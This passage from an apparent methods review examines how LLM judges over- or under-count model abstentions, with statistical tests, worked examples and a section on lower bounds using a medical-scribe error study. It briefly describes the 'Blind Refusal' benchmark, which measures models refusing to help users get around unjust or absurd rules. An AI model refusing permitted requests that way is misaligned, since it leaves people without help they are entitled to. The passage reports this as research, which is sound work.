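Step 3 uses a t-test. Let *d* be the person's share minus the judge's share, *s* the standard deviation of the same difference across individual replies, and *n* the number of replies. The test statistic is:

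*t* = (*d* − ε) / (*s*/√*n*)

Suppose a judge and an annotator give the same label to 110 of 120 replies. On the other 10, most of the remaining annotators agree with the judge four times and with the annotator six times. The judge's share is then 114 of 120 (95.0%) and the annotator's is 116 of 120 (96.7%), so *d* is 0.017. The judge passes easily with ε at 0.15, where *t* is about −5, but does not pass with ε at zero, where *t* is about +0.6.

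Whether a judge passes therefore depends heavily on ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers or students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, because replacing a more expensive annotator saves more money. In their experiments with six language models and ten datasets, nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, although with ε at 0.1 a good judge usually needed 100 to 150 items to pass.

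Jung and Gonen used this test for PhantomBench, a benchmark of invented terms and names. Four graduate students, one of them an author of the paper, labelled 120 replies from different datasets and question types. With ε set to 0.15, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded against all four annotators, a winning rate of 1.00.

Jung and Gonen take this to show that the judge agreed with the other annotators at least as often as any single person did. The winning rate supports a weaker conclusion, because ε allows the judge to do somewhat worse. Suppose all four annotators agreed on every one of the 120 replies, 30 of which were abstentions, and the judge missed 11 of the 30. Against each annotator, *d* would be 11 ÷ 120, or 0.092, and *t* would be about −2.2, low enough for the judge to succeed even after the correction for four tests. The judge would have a winning rate of 1.00 with a recall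 of 63%.

The PhantomBench judge did better than the judge in the invented example. Jung and Gonen also report its average share from step 2, which Calderon and colleagues call the average advantage probability. It was 0.98, whereas the invented judge would have scored 0.91. On average, then, the PhantomBench judge did worse than the annotator left out on only two or three of the 120 replies. But Jung and Gonen don't report how many of the 120 replies were abstentions. If all of the judge's losses were misses, its recall could be around 90% with 30 abstentions, but below 80% with only 10.

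A larger problem is that a judge can pass without detecting any abstentions when they are rare. If annotators unanimously found 6 abstentions among 120 replies, a judge that labelled every reply an answer would lose on only those 6 and would pass, with an average advantage probability of 0.95. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report a dataset of summaries in which 89% of the majority ratings for factual consistency were 5 out of 5. Mistral 7B did far better than the other models on it, mainly because it also gave mostly fives. Their remedy is to weight each item by the inverse of its majority label's frequency. Abstentions and answers would then have equal total weight, and the judge that never marks an abstention would fail.

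*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a successor that handles both invented cases better and, unlike the original test, works when different people have labelled different replies. The new test repeatedly resamples the replies, draws a few human labels for each, replaces one of them with the judge's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the mixed panel's alpha is reliably no more than a small margin below the all-human panel's. The default margin allows disagreement (1 minus alpha) to rise by at most 10%.

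The margin shrinks as human agreement improves. If people have an alpha of 0.90, the mixed panel's alpha can fall only to 0.89. With a panel of three, the judge that missed 11 of 30 abstentions would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.82, and the judge that never marked an abstention would lower it to about 0.48, so both would fail. Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each used the best of several prompting methods. About 100 items were often enough.

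Both tests help researchers decide whether a judge can replace a human annotator. Neither distinguishes abstentions the judge missed from ones it wrongly reported, so researchers who want to publish an abstention rate also need the four-cell table of the judge's verdicts against the human labels.

### Replies with more than one defensible label

Majority votes and discussions both produce a single reference label for every reply, but competent reviewers sometimes disagree even when they understand the rule and read the reply carefully. For example, if a reply includes both a statement that an invented term is unfamiliar and a guess at its meaning, one reviewer could reasonably call it an abstention and another a hedged answer.

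*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, examines how to check judges when many items have more than one correct rating. It shows that the result depends on how researchers ask people for ratings, combine those ratings, and measure agreement between people and the judge. In its experiments, common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

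A comparison with human review can favor the wrong judge. In an invented example, reviewers agree on 80 of 100 replies and split on the other 20, where a narrow majority always chooses "answer".

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 clear replies | 78 | 70 |
| Label given to the 20 split replies | Abstention | Answer |
| Agreement with the majority label | 78% | 90% |
| Agreement if both labels are acceptable on split replies | 98% | 90% |

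Judge B appears better because it follows a slight human preference on the 20 replies that have no single right label, but Judge A makes far fewer real mistakes. If reviewers marked every label they found defensible instead of choosing one, the researchers could identify those 20 replies and stop counting them against either judge.

A split vote alone doesn't prove that a reply has two defensible labels. Calderon and colleagues list several other causes of disagreement, including unclear guidelines and annotators who aren't suited to the task. Asking reviewers to explain their labels can help separate these causes. If one reviewer overlooked a sentence, the reply has a single correct label. If they interpreted "commits to an answer" differently, the researchers can revise the rule.

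For abstention, a more detailed rule can resolve many of these cases. Jung and Gonen wrote a second judge prompt with six categories of reply, and they count one of them, guesses based on the parts of an invented term, as abstention. This makes the labels more consistent, but another study could just as reasonably count such guesses as answers. As with partial abstentions, publishing the rate both ways would show readers how much the rate depends on that choice.

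## Do judges count too many abstentions or too few?

Researchers have used "conservative" both for judges that count too few abstentions and for judges that count too many, so readers can't tell from the word alone whether a judged rate is likely to be too low or too high.

One meaning is "reluctant to mark an abstention". *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way to describe a phrase search run on questions whose source documents may disagree. The search checks only the model's final answer for phrases such as "no consensus" or "cannot answer", and doesn't count an empty answer as an abstention, so most of its errors are probably missed abstentions.

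*Blind Refusal* (2026) tests whether models will help users get around unjust or absurd rules. A refusal counts as "blind" if the judge finds neither engagement in the reply nor an independent harm in the request. The judge found engagement more often than two human reviewers did, which made it less likely to call a refusal blind. When it found no engagement, the reviewers' consensus agreed 96% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many blind refusals the judge missed.

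"Conservative" can also describe a judge that readily marks responses as abstentions. Xie and colleagues report a "conservative bias" in a judge that found abstentions where a human annotator saw answers. Their study is about models that try to answer unanswerable questions, and the extra abstentions make this failure look rarer than it is. A judge that is reluctant to mark abstentions is conservative about a different claim, because it tends to understate how often models abstain.

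### Judges that missed more than they invented

The main evidence of under-counting comes from AbstentionBench. Before choosing a judge, Kirichenko and colleagues compared three candidates with human labels and published the precision and recall of each. These two figures are enough to calculate how far a judge's total is from the true one. The number of abstentions that a judge marks correctly equals its recall times the true count, and it also equals its precision times the judged count. Therefore:

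judged count / true count = recall / precision

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Judged count / true count | Missed | Wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 10 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 15 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 14 | 2 |

The last two columns are reconstructed from the published accuracy, precision and recall of all three judges, which fit a test set of 150 replies with 60 abstentions. In that set, the true abstention rate is 40%, and the two larger judges would each label 32% of replies as abstentions.

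If a judge's errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur about 0.8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 14 to 2 about 0.4%. The two larger judges therefore did under-count abstentions on replies like these. Llama 3.1 8B's errors split 10 to 8, which shows no clear direction.

Kirichenko and colleagues chose the 8B model because it had the highest recall and was the cheapest to run. By this reconstruction, the 8B and 70B models each made 18 mistakes, but the 8B model's false abstentions and missed abstentions nearly cancelled out in its total count.

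The sample limits how far these results apply. All 300 labelled replies, half of which formed the final test, came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and the questions came from the benchmark's general datasets, not its maths and science ones. The researchers also chose a mix of replies based on whether the question deserved an abstention and whether a first version of the judge had marked one. Because of this selection, the ratio on the whole benchmark could differ from 0.80.

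Some of the misses may have been partial abstentions that the final comparison counted as abstentions and the judges took for answers. All three judges also date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about the models that researchers use as judges in 2026.

### An audit with the opposite result

Li and colleagues found that their detector counted too many abstentions on the same benchmark. They had trained models to compare chains of reasoning and used AbstentionBench to test whether this improved abstention. The detector first searches the final answer for phrases such as "not enough information". If it finds none, GPT-4.1-mini classifies the full response using AbstentionBench's prompt. Three annotators labelled 100 replies without seeing the detector's results, and the majority label served as the reference.

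| | Annotators: abstention | Annotators: answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector: abstention** | 30 | 13 | 43 |
| **Detector: answer** | 3 | 54 | 57 |
| **Total** | 33 | 67 | 100 |

The detector's recall was 91% and its precision 70%, so it marked 1.3 times as many abstentions as the annotators did. Doubtful human labels are unlikely to explain the gap, because all three annotators agreed on 93 of the 100 replies. The detector wrongly marked 13 replies as abstentions and missed 3 real ones. A split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if both kinds of error were equally likely.

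According to the error analysis, most false positives arose because the judge gave too much weight to hedging. In some replies, the model reasoned at length about missing information but still ended with a definite answer. In others, the final answer was "No" or "Neither", which the judge took for a refusal to answer. Of the three misses, two were replies containing a prominent number or option letter that the detector mistook for an answer. The annotators had split two to one on the third.

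The phrase search made 19 of the detector's 43 marks, and the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, made the other 24. The error analysis discusses the false positives as the judge's mistakes. If all 13 false positives were the judge's, more than half of its marks were wrong by the annotators' standard. The detector as a whole looked considerably more accurate because the phrase search catches the easy cases.

### Ten disagreements to six

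Xie and colleagues provide weaker evidence of over-counting. They drew 100 random replies to unanswerable questions and had one annotator label them by the same criteria as the judge. The judge and the annotator agreed on 84. Only the judge marked an abstention in 10 of the 16 disagreements, and only the annotator did in the other six.

A 10 to 6 split in errors does not establish whether judges count too many abstentions or too few. If both kinds of error were equally likely, 16 errors would divide at least this unevenly about 45% of the time. The judged abstention rate in the sample was 4 percentage points above the human rate, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points below to 12 points above.

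Xie and colleagues consider the bias acceptable because it doesn't systematically favour any model. Their check can't show this, since all 100 replies came from GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge. The judge might classify its own hedges differently from those of the eight other models in the main comparison. The sample also contained no answerable questions, so it can't show how often the judge counts a sound answer as an abstention.

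In a separate check on GPT-4o-mini's replies, three judges agreed with one another about abstention 92.3% of the time on average, compared with 84% agreement between GPT-4o-mini and the annotator. The judges may have interpreted these replies in a similar way that differed from the annotator's, but there was only one annotator, so some of the 16 disagreements could be the annotator's mistakes.

In AgentAbstain, the judge's few errors were also mostly over-counts of abstentions. All four errors found in Liu and colleagues' own check were over-counts, but four are too few to establish a direction.

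### Does the labelling rule explain the difference?

Part of the over-count in the audit by Li and colleagues arises because the annotators and the judge used different rules. The annotators counted any concrete answer as an answer, even if the reasoning around it was full of doubt. The judge's prompt came from AbstentionBench, which lets caveats and expressions of uncertainty count towards abstention. When a model hedged and then answered, the judge could follow its instructions and still disagree with the annotators. But marking a plain "No" as an abstention is a mistake under either rule. The paper doesn't divide the 13 false positives between these two types, so the judge's error rate under its own rule could be much lower.

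The same verdicts can over-count or under-count abstentions, depending on the rule the human reviewers follow. In an invented example, 100 replies include 25 plain abstentions, 15 hedged answers and 60 plain answers. A judge marks 30 replies as abstentions, including all the plain abstentions and 5 of the hedged answers. If the reviewers treat hedged answers as answers, the true count is 25 and the judge over-counts by 5. If they treat hedged answers as abstentions, the true count is 40 and the judge under-counts by 10.

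In *Blind Refusal*, one judge applied both clear and vague labels. Its agreement with the two reviewers was nearly perfect on whether a reply helped, deflected or refused outright (kappa of 0.89 and 0.93), but much lower on whether the reply showed engagement (0.59 and 0.51). The judge was the same in both tasks, so its general ability can't explain the difference. A label such as "engagement" leaves more room for interpretation, and the judge consistently marked "yes" too often compared with the reviewers.

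Limiting a judge to two labels can remove nearly all of its disagreement with people. In one task in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to label each reply as either a refusal or a hallucination. Human labels matched the judge's on all 200 randomly sampled replies, so the true error rate is probably below 1.5%. In two other checks, one of which compared answers with a reference, people and the judge agreed on 83.3% and 85.8% of replies. The simple task may also have produced simpler replies, so the perfect agreement can't be credited to the two-label limit alone.

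These comparisons suggest that a broad or vague rule makes one-sided errors more likely, but they don't show which side the errors will fall on. A judge may apply "expresses uncertainty" to more replies than people do and count too many abstentions, or it may look only for outright refusals and count too few. To separate the effect of the rule from that of the judge, researchers could reverse how the rule treats hedged answers, give the new rule to both the reviewers and the judge, and repeat the comparison on the same replies.

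### Does it matter if the judge sees the reasoning?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before their final answer. This reasoning often includes doubts that the model later drops, so a judge that reads it sees more hedging. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect with two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1. Their judge normally read only the final answer. When it also read the reasoning, the models' abstention recall rose and their precision fell. The judge therefore marked more replies as abstentions on questions that deserved one, but a larger share of all the replies it marked were on questions that did not.

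Kirichenko and colleagues also observed that the models often expressed doubts in their reasoning and then gave a confident final answer. The same pattern produced false positives in the audit by Li and colleagues, whose judge read the full response, so visible reasoning is a likely cause of that over-count. The AbstentionBench experiment shows that the judged abstention rate rises when the judge reads the reasoning, but it doesn't show which version is more accurate because it didn't include human labels for the two versions.

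A judge that reads only the final answer can make the opposite error and miss an abstention. Suppose a model writes "The dose depends on the dog's weight, which you haven't given. For a 10 kg dog it would be 50 mg" and then puts "50 mg" in its answer box. A judge that sees only the box will find an unqualified answer, although the user has read that the question can't be answered without the dog's weight. Researchers can avoid both errors by giving the judge exactly the text a user would see.

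### Do stronger judges count fewer abstentions?

According to the reconstruction above, the two larger models in the AbstentionBench comparison each marked 48 replies as abstentions, while Llama 3.1 8B marked 58. All three had almost the same accuracy (0.88 for both Llama models and 0.89 for GPT-4o), so the main difference was that the larger models had fewer false positives and more misses.

These studies do not establish that stronger judges generally under-count abstentions. GPT-4.1-mini is newer than all three of these judges, and it over-counted with the same prompt. GPT-5.4, the judge in AgentAbstain, is much newer and also made more false positives than misses. The studies differed in the models tested, the human rules and the text visible to the judge, so none isolates the effect of the judge's strength. Only Kirichenko and colleagues gave several judges the same replies and reported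 both kinds of error, but three judges are too few to reveal a trend.

### Do judges react to doubt itself?

Hedging might also influence judges regardless of the labelling rule. Datta and Baitalik (2026) tested this for judgments of correctness in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, a student workshop paper at the ACL 2026 computational linguistics conference. They used 320 short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. For each question in each language, they wrote a correct and an incorrect answer, each in a plain and a hedged version ("I think", "probably"), which made 5,120 items. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw the question, a reference answer and one candidate answer, and decided whether the candidate was correct.

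In a pilot with 80 items, the judge accepted 19 of 20 correct plain answers (95%) but only 12 of 20 correct hedged ones (60%), which suggested a strong bias against hedging. These answers all came from five questions. Datta and Baitalik then found that some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous. After they rewrote the sentence templates and expanded the test, the judge accepted 99.84% of the correct plain answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones.

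Hedging still mattered when the judge had to compare two answers.

| Pair shown to the judge (1,280 of each) | Plain answer preferred | Hedged answer preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, plain incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge almost always preferred the plain answer when both were correct, though it could have declared a tie. But it almost never chose a plain wrong answer over a hedged right one. Datta and Baitalik conclude that confidence acted as a tie-breaker in this task, and warn against treating the result as a general bias against hedging. A short reference answer may make the plain version look like a closer match. The study used only one judge and had no human labels for comparison.

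None of these tests measures abstention, since a judge that rejected correct hedged answers would raise a model's error rate without changing its abstention rate. The results are relevant to the false positives that Li and colleagues found because they show that a judge can ignore hedging almost completely when comparing one short answer with a reference. The AbstentionBench prompt, by contrast, includes an instruction to look for uncertainty, and the replies were much harder to read, with long reasoning instead of a single "I think". A direct test would give a judge matched plain and hedged answers, with a rule that both count as answers, and measure how often it marked the hedged ones as abstentions.

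### One judge can err in both directions

How researchers choose replies for an audit also affects the apparent direction of error. Li and colleagues deliberately included many supposed abstentions on answerable questions. These made up 19 of the detector's 43 marks (44%), compared with about 7% for one of their 14-billion-parameter models on the full benchmark. The ratio of 43 to 33 therefore doesn't estimate the over-count on the full benchmark.

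The detector probably still counts too many abstentions, however. In the audit, GPT-4.1-mini marked only five replies to answerable questions as abstentions. If it was responsible for all 13 false positives, at least eight of the 24 marks on unanswerable questions, or a third, must have been false. In each of these cases, the detector counted an answer as an abstention. The detector marked 22.7% of the 14-billion-parameter model's replies as abstentions. At the audit's error rates, at least 7 of those percentage points would be false, while missed abstentions would add back only about 4.

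A judge with fixed recall and a fixed false-positive rate can count too many abstentions on one dataset and too few on another, depending on the true abstention rate. As abstentions become more common, the judge has more of them to miss and fewer answers to mistake for abstentions, so its error shifts toward undercounting. The table applies the recall and false-positive rates of the three AbstentionBench judges to datasets with different true rates. The false-positive rates, again from the reconstruction, are 8.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.2% for GPT-4o.

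| True abstention rate | Llama 3.1 8B reports | Llama 3.3 70B reports | GPT-4o reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 23.8% | 17.7% | 17.1% |
| 40% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| 70% | 61.0% | 53.5% | 54.3% |

Every judge counts too many abstentions when the true rate is low and too few when it is high. The switch happens at a true rate of about 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, 12% for Llama 3.3 70B and 9% for GPT-4o. These errors make datasets look more alike than they are. With the 8B judge, true rates of 5% and 70% are 65 points apart, but the judged rates are only 48 points apart.

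These figures illustrate the mechanism but can't be used as corrections, partly because the false-positive rates are based on only two to eight mistakes in a non-random sample. The rates also vary between datasets. On MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers removed the patient's details, some models had a judged abstention recall close to zero. It could not have been so low if the 8B judge had wrongly marked 8.9% of the answers there as abstentions.

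## When is a judged abstention rate a lower bound?

A judged abstention rate is a lower bound on the true rate if the judge misses at least as many abstentions as it falsely reports. Both counts depend on how often the model abstains, so the same judge can give a lower bound for one model and an overestimate for another. The bottom of a confidence interval and the lowest rate that a panel's votes allow are different kinds of bound, and neither accounts for mistakes that all the judges make.

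### The condition

Let π be the true abstention rate, *s* the judge's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. The judge marks a share *s* of the abstentions and a share *f* of the other replies:

judged rate = π*s* + (1 − π)*f*

As a share of all replies, the judge misses π(1 − *s*) and wrongly marks (1 − π)*f*. The judged rate is no higher than the true rate if the first quantity is at least as large as the second. Solving for π gives:

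π ≥ *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*)

With a recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the threshold is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.23), or 8%. If a model abstains on 30% of questions, the judge correctly marks 23.1% of replies as abstentions and wrongly marks another 1.4%, so the judged rate of 24.5% is a lower bound. If the model abstains on only 5%, the judge correctly marks 3.85% and wrongly marks 1.9%, so the judged rate of 5.75% is too high.

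Researchers don't know the true rate, but they can compare the judged rate with the same 8% threshold. The two rates are equal at the threshold, and they rise together as long as recall is higher than the false-positive rate. If the judged rate is above 8%, the true rate is too, and the judged rate is a lower bound.

The table gives the threshold for other judges.

| Recall | False-positive rate 0.5% | False-positive rate 2% | False-positive rate 5% |
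|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| 90% | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| 98% | 20% | 50% | 71% |

Higher recall raises the threshold because the judge has fewer misses to offset its false positives. At a false-positive rate of 2%, a judge with 98% recall is more accurate than the judge with 77% recall, but it gives a lower bound only if at least half of the replies are abstentions. A judge that never misses an abstention can only over-count. The AgentAbstain judge found every abstention in its first human check and wrongly marked four other replies as abstentions, so on that evidence alone, its judged rate would be an upper bound.

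### What a human check can support

The threshold is only as reliable as the estimates of recall and the false-positive rate. In a hypothetical check, people label 200 random replies from a study and find 60 abstentions. The judge marks 46 of these, along with 3 of the other 140 replies. Its estimated recall is 77% and its estimated false-positive rate is 2.1%, which puts the threshold at about 8%. The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals are a recall of 86% and a false-positive rate of 6.1%, which would put the threshold at about 30%. Both estimates are unlikely to be wrong by that much in the same direction, but the check doesn't firmly establish that a judged rate of 24.5% is a lower bound.

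Researchers can make a safer claim by using only the judge's precision. The replies that a judge correctly marks are some or all of the true abstentions, so:

true rate ≥ precision × judged rate

In the same check, 46 of the 49 marked replies were abstentions, a precision of 94% with a lower 95% limit of about 83%. Multiplying the judged rate of 24.5% by 0.83 gives about 20%, so the researchers can say with reasonable confidence that at least a fifth of the replies in the study were abstentions. This bound doesn't depend on how many abstentions the judge missed.

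This method requires people to review only the replies that the judge marked, as reviewers did for *The Alignment Veto*. They found a precision of about 73%, so about 73% of that judge's count would be a lower bound on the number of refusals, before allowing for sampling error.

### Sampling error

A confidence interval around a judged rate usually reflects only how much the rate might change with another sample of similar questions. If a judge marks 245 of 1,000 replies as abstentions, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 27%. The lower limit allows for an unusually large number of abstentions in the sample, but not for answers that the judge mistook for abstentions.

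A larger sample makes this problem easier to overlook because it narrows the interval around the wrong rate. In the example with a true rate of 5%, the judged rate over 10,000 replies would be about 5.75%, with an interval from 5.3% to 6.2%, which is entirely above the true rate.

A lower bound for similar questions in general has to allow for both sources of error. Multiplying the lower limit of the judged rate (22%) by the lower limit of the precision (83%) gives about 18%. Each limit has about a 2.5% chance of being too high, so the combined claim is right at least 95% of the time. If the claim concerns only the 1,000 replies the judge read, the sampling of questions doesn't matter and the earlier figure of 20% applies.

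### Split votes and unanimity

Researchers get another range for the abstention rate by counting every split vote in a panel first as an answer and then as an abstention. With three judges, the lower figure is the share of replies that all three mark as abstentions, and the upper figure is the share that at least one marks that way. Any voting rule that follows the judges when they are unanimous must give a rate within this range.

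If three judges with a recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 2% err independently, the voting formulas give these results:

| Votes required | Judged rate if the true rate is 30% | Judged rate if the true rate is 5% | Lowest true rate at which the judged rate is a lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.001% |
| At least two | 26.1% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Any one | 33.8% | 10.5% | 83% |

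Requiring a unanimous vote appears to guarantee a lower bound here, because three judges almost never make the same false positive by chance. But the bound is loose. At a true abstention rate of 30%, the unanimous estimate is less than half the true rate. A majority vote also gives a lower bound in that case, and its estimate is much closer.

The guarantee no longer holds if the judges share false positives. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 replies are abstentions and that another 40 are hedged answers that all three judges wrongly mark as abstentions. Each judge independently catches 77% of the real abstentions and makes no other false positives. A majority vote would mark 83 replies as abstentions, 43 of them correctly. Requiring unanimity would reduce the total to 63, still above the true 50, and only 23 of the 63 would be real abstentions.

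At least one judge marks 89 of the replies as abstentions, so the range from split votes runs from 6.3% to 8.9% and excludes the true rate of 5%. The range can also fall below the true rate. If all three judges miss the same 15% of abstentions and make no other mistakes, no votes are split, and a true rate of 30% gives a range with both ends at 25.5%. The range covers every way the panel might resolve its disagreements, but it bounds the true rate only if the judges' unanimous labels are right.

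### A strict panel for medical notes

AI medical scribes draft clinical notes from consultations. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately strict panel to count the errors in such notes. Their judges decided whether alleged errors were real rather than whether replies were abstentions, but the conditions for a lower bound are the same.

Three commercial scribes produced 565 notes from 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations. Claude Opus 5 searched each note in twelve separate passes and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then compared each alleged error with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if doing so was at all defensible. GPT-5.4 settled their disagreements. The panel accepted 618 alleged errors, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least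 one.

Fox and colleagues call the 31.3% a floor for the errors their method missed, "though not for any it wrongly kept". The caveat matters because a strict panel can still accept false errors. Their published votes also show how much the kinds of bound can differ on the same data.

| Share of alleged errors accepted | Estimate or range |
|---|---|
| Panel's result | 10.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.9–12.1% |
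| All split votes rejected, then all accepted | 7.2–20.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 with a lenient instruction | 79.0% |

The confidence interval allows for several alleged errors coming from the same consultation. Treating them as independent would have made the interval about half as wide. The third row is calculated from 423 unanimous acceptances, 812 split votes and 4,663 unanimous rejections.

The last row comes from a separate experiment on 1,295 of the alleged errors. Claude Opus 5 had accepted 9.3% of these under the strict instruction. Fox and colleagues then changed only the instruction, telling the model to accept anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor, and it accepted 79%. This is far outside the range from split votes, because that range covers only disagreements between judges who follow the same instruction. Neither instruction is necessarily the right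 one, so the experiment doesn't show that 79% of the alleged errors were real.

In this sample, the lenient review accepted all 134 errors that the panel had accepted and 889 more, so the panel's stricter count is a lower bound on the lenient one. Similarly, if a wide labelling rule for abstention counts everything that a narrow rule counts, a lower bound under the narrow rule also applies under the wide one. The reverse does not hold, so a lower bound on a rate that includes hedged answers is little guide to how often a model gives no answer.

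### Checking what the panel accepted and rejected

To tell whether the panel missed more errors than it wrongly accepted, someone had to review both the errors it accepted and those it rejected. A physician among the study's authors reviewed 21 accepted errors and upheld 20. An independent clinician reviewed another 12 and upheld all of them. Both judges had accepted the one error that the physician rejected, so the unanimous votes included a mistake by the physician's standard. With 20 of 21 upheld, the 95% interval for precision is 77% to 99%, so up to about 140 of the 618 accepted errors could be false positives.

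The two clinicians also reviewed 13 alleged errors that the panel had rejected despite rating them highly important. These were mixed in, unlabelled, with the accepted ones. The clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. In one, the note had turned a general explanation about meningitis into a rash the clinician had supposedly observed. The panel had rejected 1,697 alleged errors with this importance rating. If only a tenth of them were genuine, the panel would have missed about 170 errors, more than the 140 it might have wrongly accepted. By the clinicians' standard, the count of 618 is therefore very likely a lower bound.

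This conclusion depends on whether the clinicians were willing to reject reported errors that weren't real. Together they rejected only one of the 46 items they reviewed, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown. That tendency would make the panel's accepted errors look more reliable and its rejections more mistaken. Both effects would favour the claim that the count is a lower bound. Including some invented errors in the sample would have tested for this tendency.

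The panel's rejections fared better in a separate audit. GPT-5.5, which had also been one of the two judges, reread 40 rejected claims that a note had left something out. It classified 26 of the omissions as unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note, and found the supposedly missing fact elsewhere in the note in 10 cases. It marked only 3 rejections as wrong. In the last case, the fact had never come up in the consultation. The physician reviewed 10 of the 40, including those 3, and agreed with the panel on 8 and gave no verdict on the other 2.

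The two reviews differed in their samples and their questions. In the audit of omissions, the physician decided whether the study should have counted the omission. In the mixed sample, the question was whether the alleged error was a genuine documentation failure. The panel may therefore have missed many errors by an ordinary clinical standard but few by its own. If it missed few by its own standard, the claim of a lower bound depends mainly on errors that none of the twelve searches proposed and on the 7,780 possible errors removed before the panel saw them, and nobody audited either group.

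The precision estimate also applies to individual errors, while the headline figure is a share of notes. At a precision of 95%, about 29 of the 618 accepted errors would be false. The share of notes with an error would fall from 31.3% to 26% if each false error were the only accepted error in its note, but it wouldn't change if they were all in notes that also had real errors. The same problem would arise if researchers counted conversations containing at least one abstention but checked the judge on individual replies.

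A lower bound measured in one setting or with one prompt may not hold for another. The scribes in this study had no access to patient records, and many of the accepted errors were invented names, sexes and dates. Excluding those categories lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%, so 31.3% can't be assumed to be a lower bound for scribes connected to patient records.

### Why lower bounds don't allow comparisons

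Suppose one model abstains bluntly ("I don't know") on 30% of questions, and another abstains on 40%, but usually indirectly. The judge detects 95% of the blunt model's abstentions and 60% of the indirect model's, with no false positives.

| | Blunt model | Hedging model |
|---|---|---|
| True abstention rate | 30% | 40% |
| Judge's recall | 95% | 60% |
| Judged abstention rate | 28.5% | 24% |

Both judged rates are valid lower bounds, but they rank the models in the wrong order. Without false positives, the order reverses when the ratio of the judge's recalls for the two models is below the inverse ratio of their true rates. Here the hedging model's true rate is 4/3 of the blunt model's, so the order reverses if the judge's recall for the hedging model is below about 71%, which is three-quarters of its recall for the blunt model.

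To show that the hedging model abstains more, its lower bound would have to be above an upper bound for the blunt model. An upper bound requires knowing how many abstentions the judge could have missed. If a human check established that the judge's recall for the blunt model was at least 90%, that model's true rate could be at most 28.5% ÷ 0.9, or 31.7%. The hedging model's lower bound of 24% is below that, so it still wouldn't show which model abstains more.

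Comparing two versions of the same model carries the same risk. If further training makes a model phrase its abstentions less directly, the judge's recall might fall from 95% to 60%. If the true abstention rate stayed at 30%, the judged rate would fall from 28.5% to 18%, and the training would appear to have made the model much more willing to guess.

The errors in the medical notes show how uneven recall can change a ranking. In the searches aimed at particular kinds of error, the panel accepted 97 of 395 alleged fabrications (24.6%) but only 78 of 1,284 alleged omissions (6.1%). By this count, fabrications are more common. If the panel had accepted omissions at the same rate as fabrications, it would have counted about 316 of them. Omissions would also be well ahead under the lenient instruction, which led Claude Opus 5 to accept between 63% and 94% of sampled items in every category with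 enough of them to compare. The order of the scribes also changed, with the panel accepting the largest share of alleged errors for Scribe C and the lenient review for Scribe B. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly for this reason.

Scores that subtract one abstention rate from another, as TRAPSBench's does, have a similar weakness, because they can be too high even when both judged rates are too low. Suppose a model abstains on 40% of unanswerable videos and 10% of answerable ones, and the judge catches 95% of the abstentions on the unanswerable videos but only 60% on the answerable ones, where the model hedges more. The judged rates are 38% and 6%. Both are lower bounds, but the difference between them is 32 points instead of 30. With an accuracy of 70%, the score would be 0.224 instead of 0.210.

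### From abstention to hallucination rates

In PhantomBench, every reply that does not abstain counts as a hallucination, so:

hallucination rate = 1 − abstention rate

When the hallucination rate is calculated as 100% minus the abstention rate, a lower bound on abstention gives an upper bound on hallucination. For example, if the true abstention rate is at least 60%, the true hallucination rate is at most 40%. A judge that under-counts abstentions therefore makes models look less truthful than they are.

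Missed abstentions distort the hallucination rate most for models that usually abstain. Jung and Gonen report an average rate of 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The table shows true rates that would produce almost exactly these results under a hypothetical judge with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate.

| | True hallucination rate | Judged hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly abstains, like Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 7.3% |
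| Mostly answers, like Gemma 3 12B | 73.4% | 73.3% |

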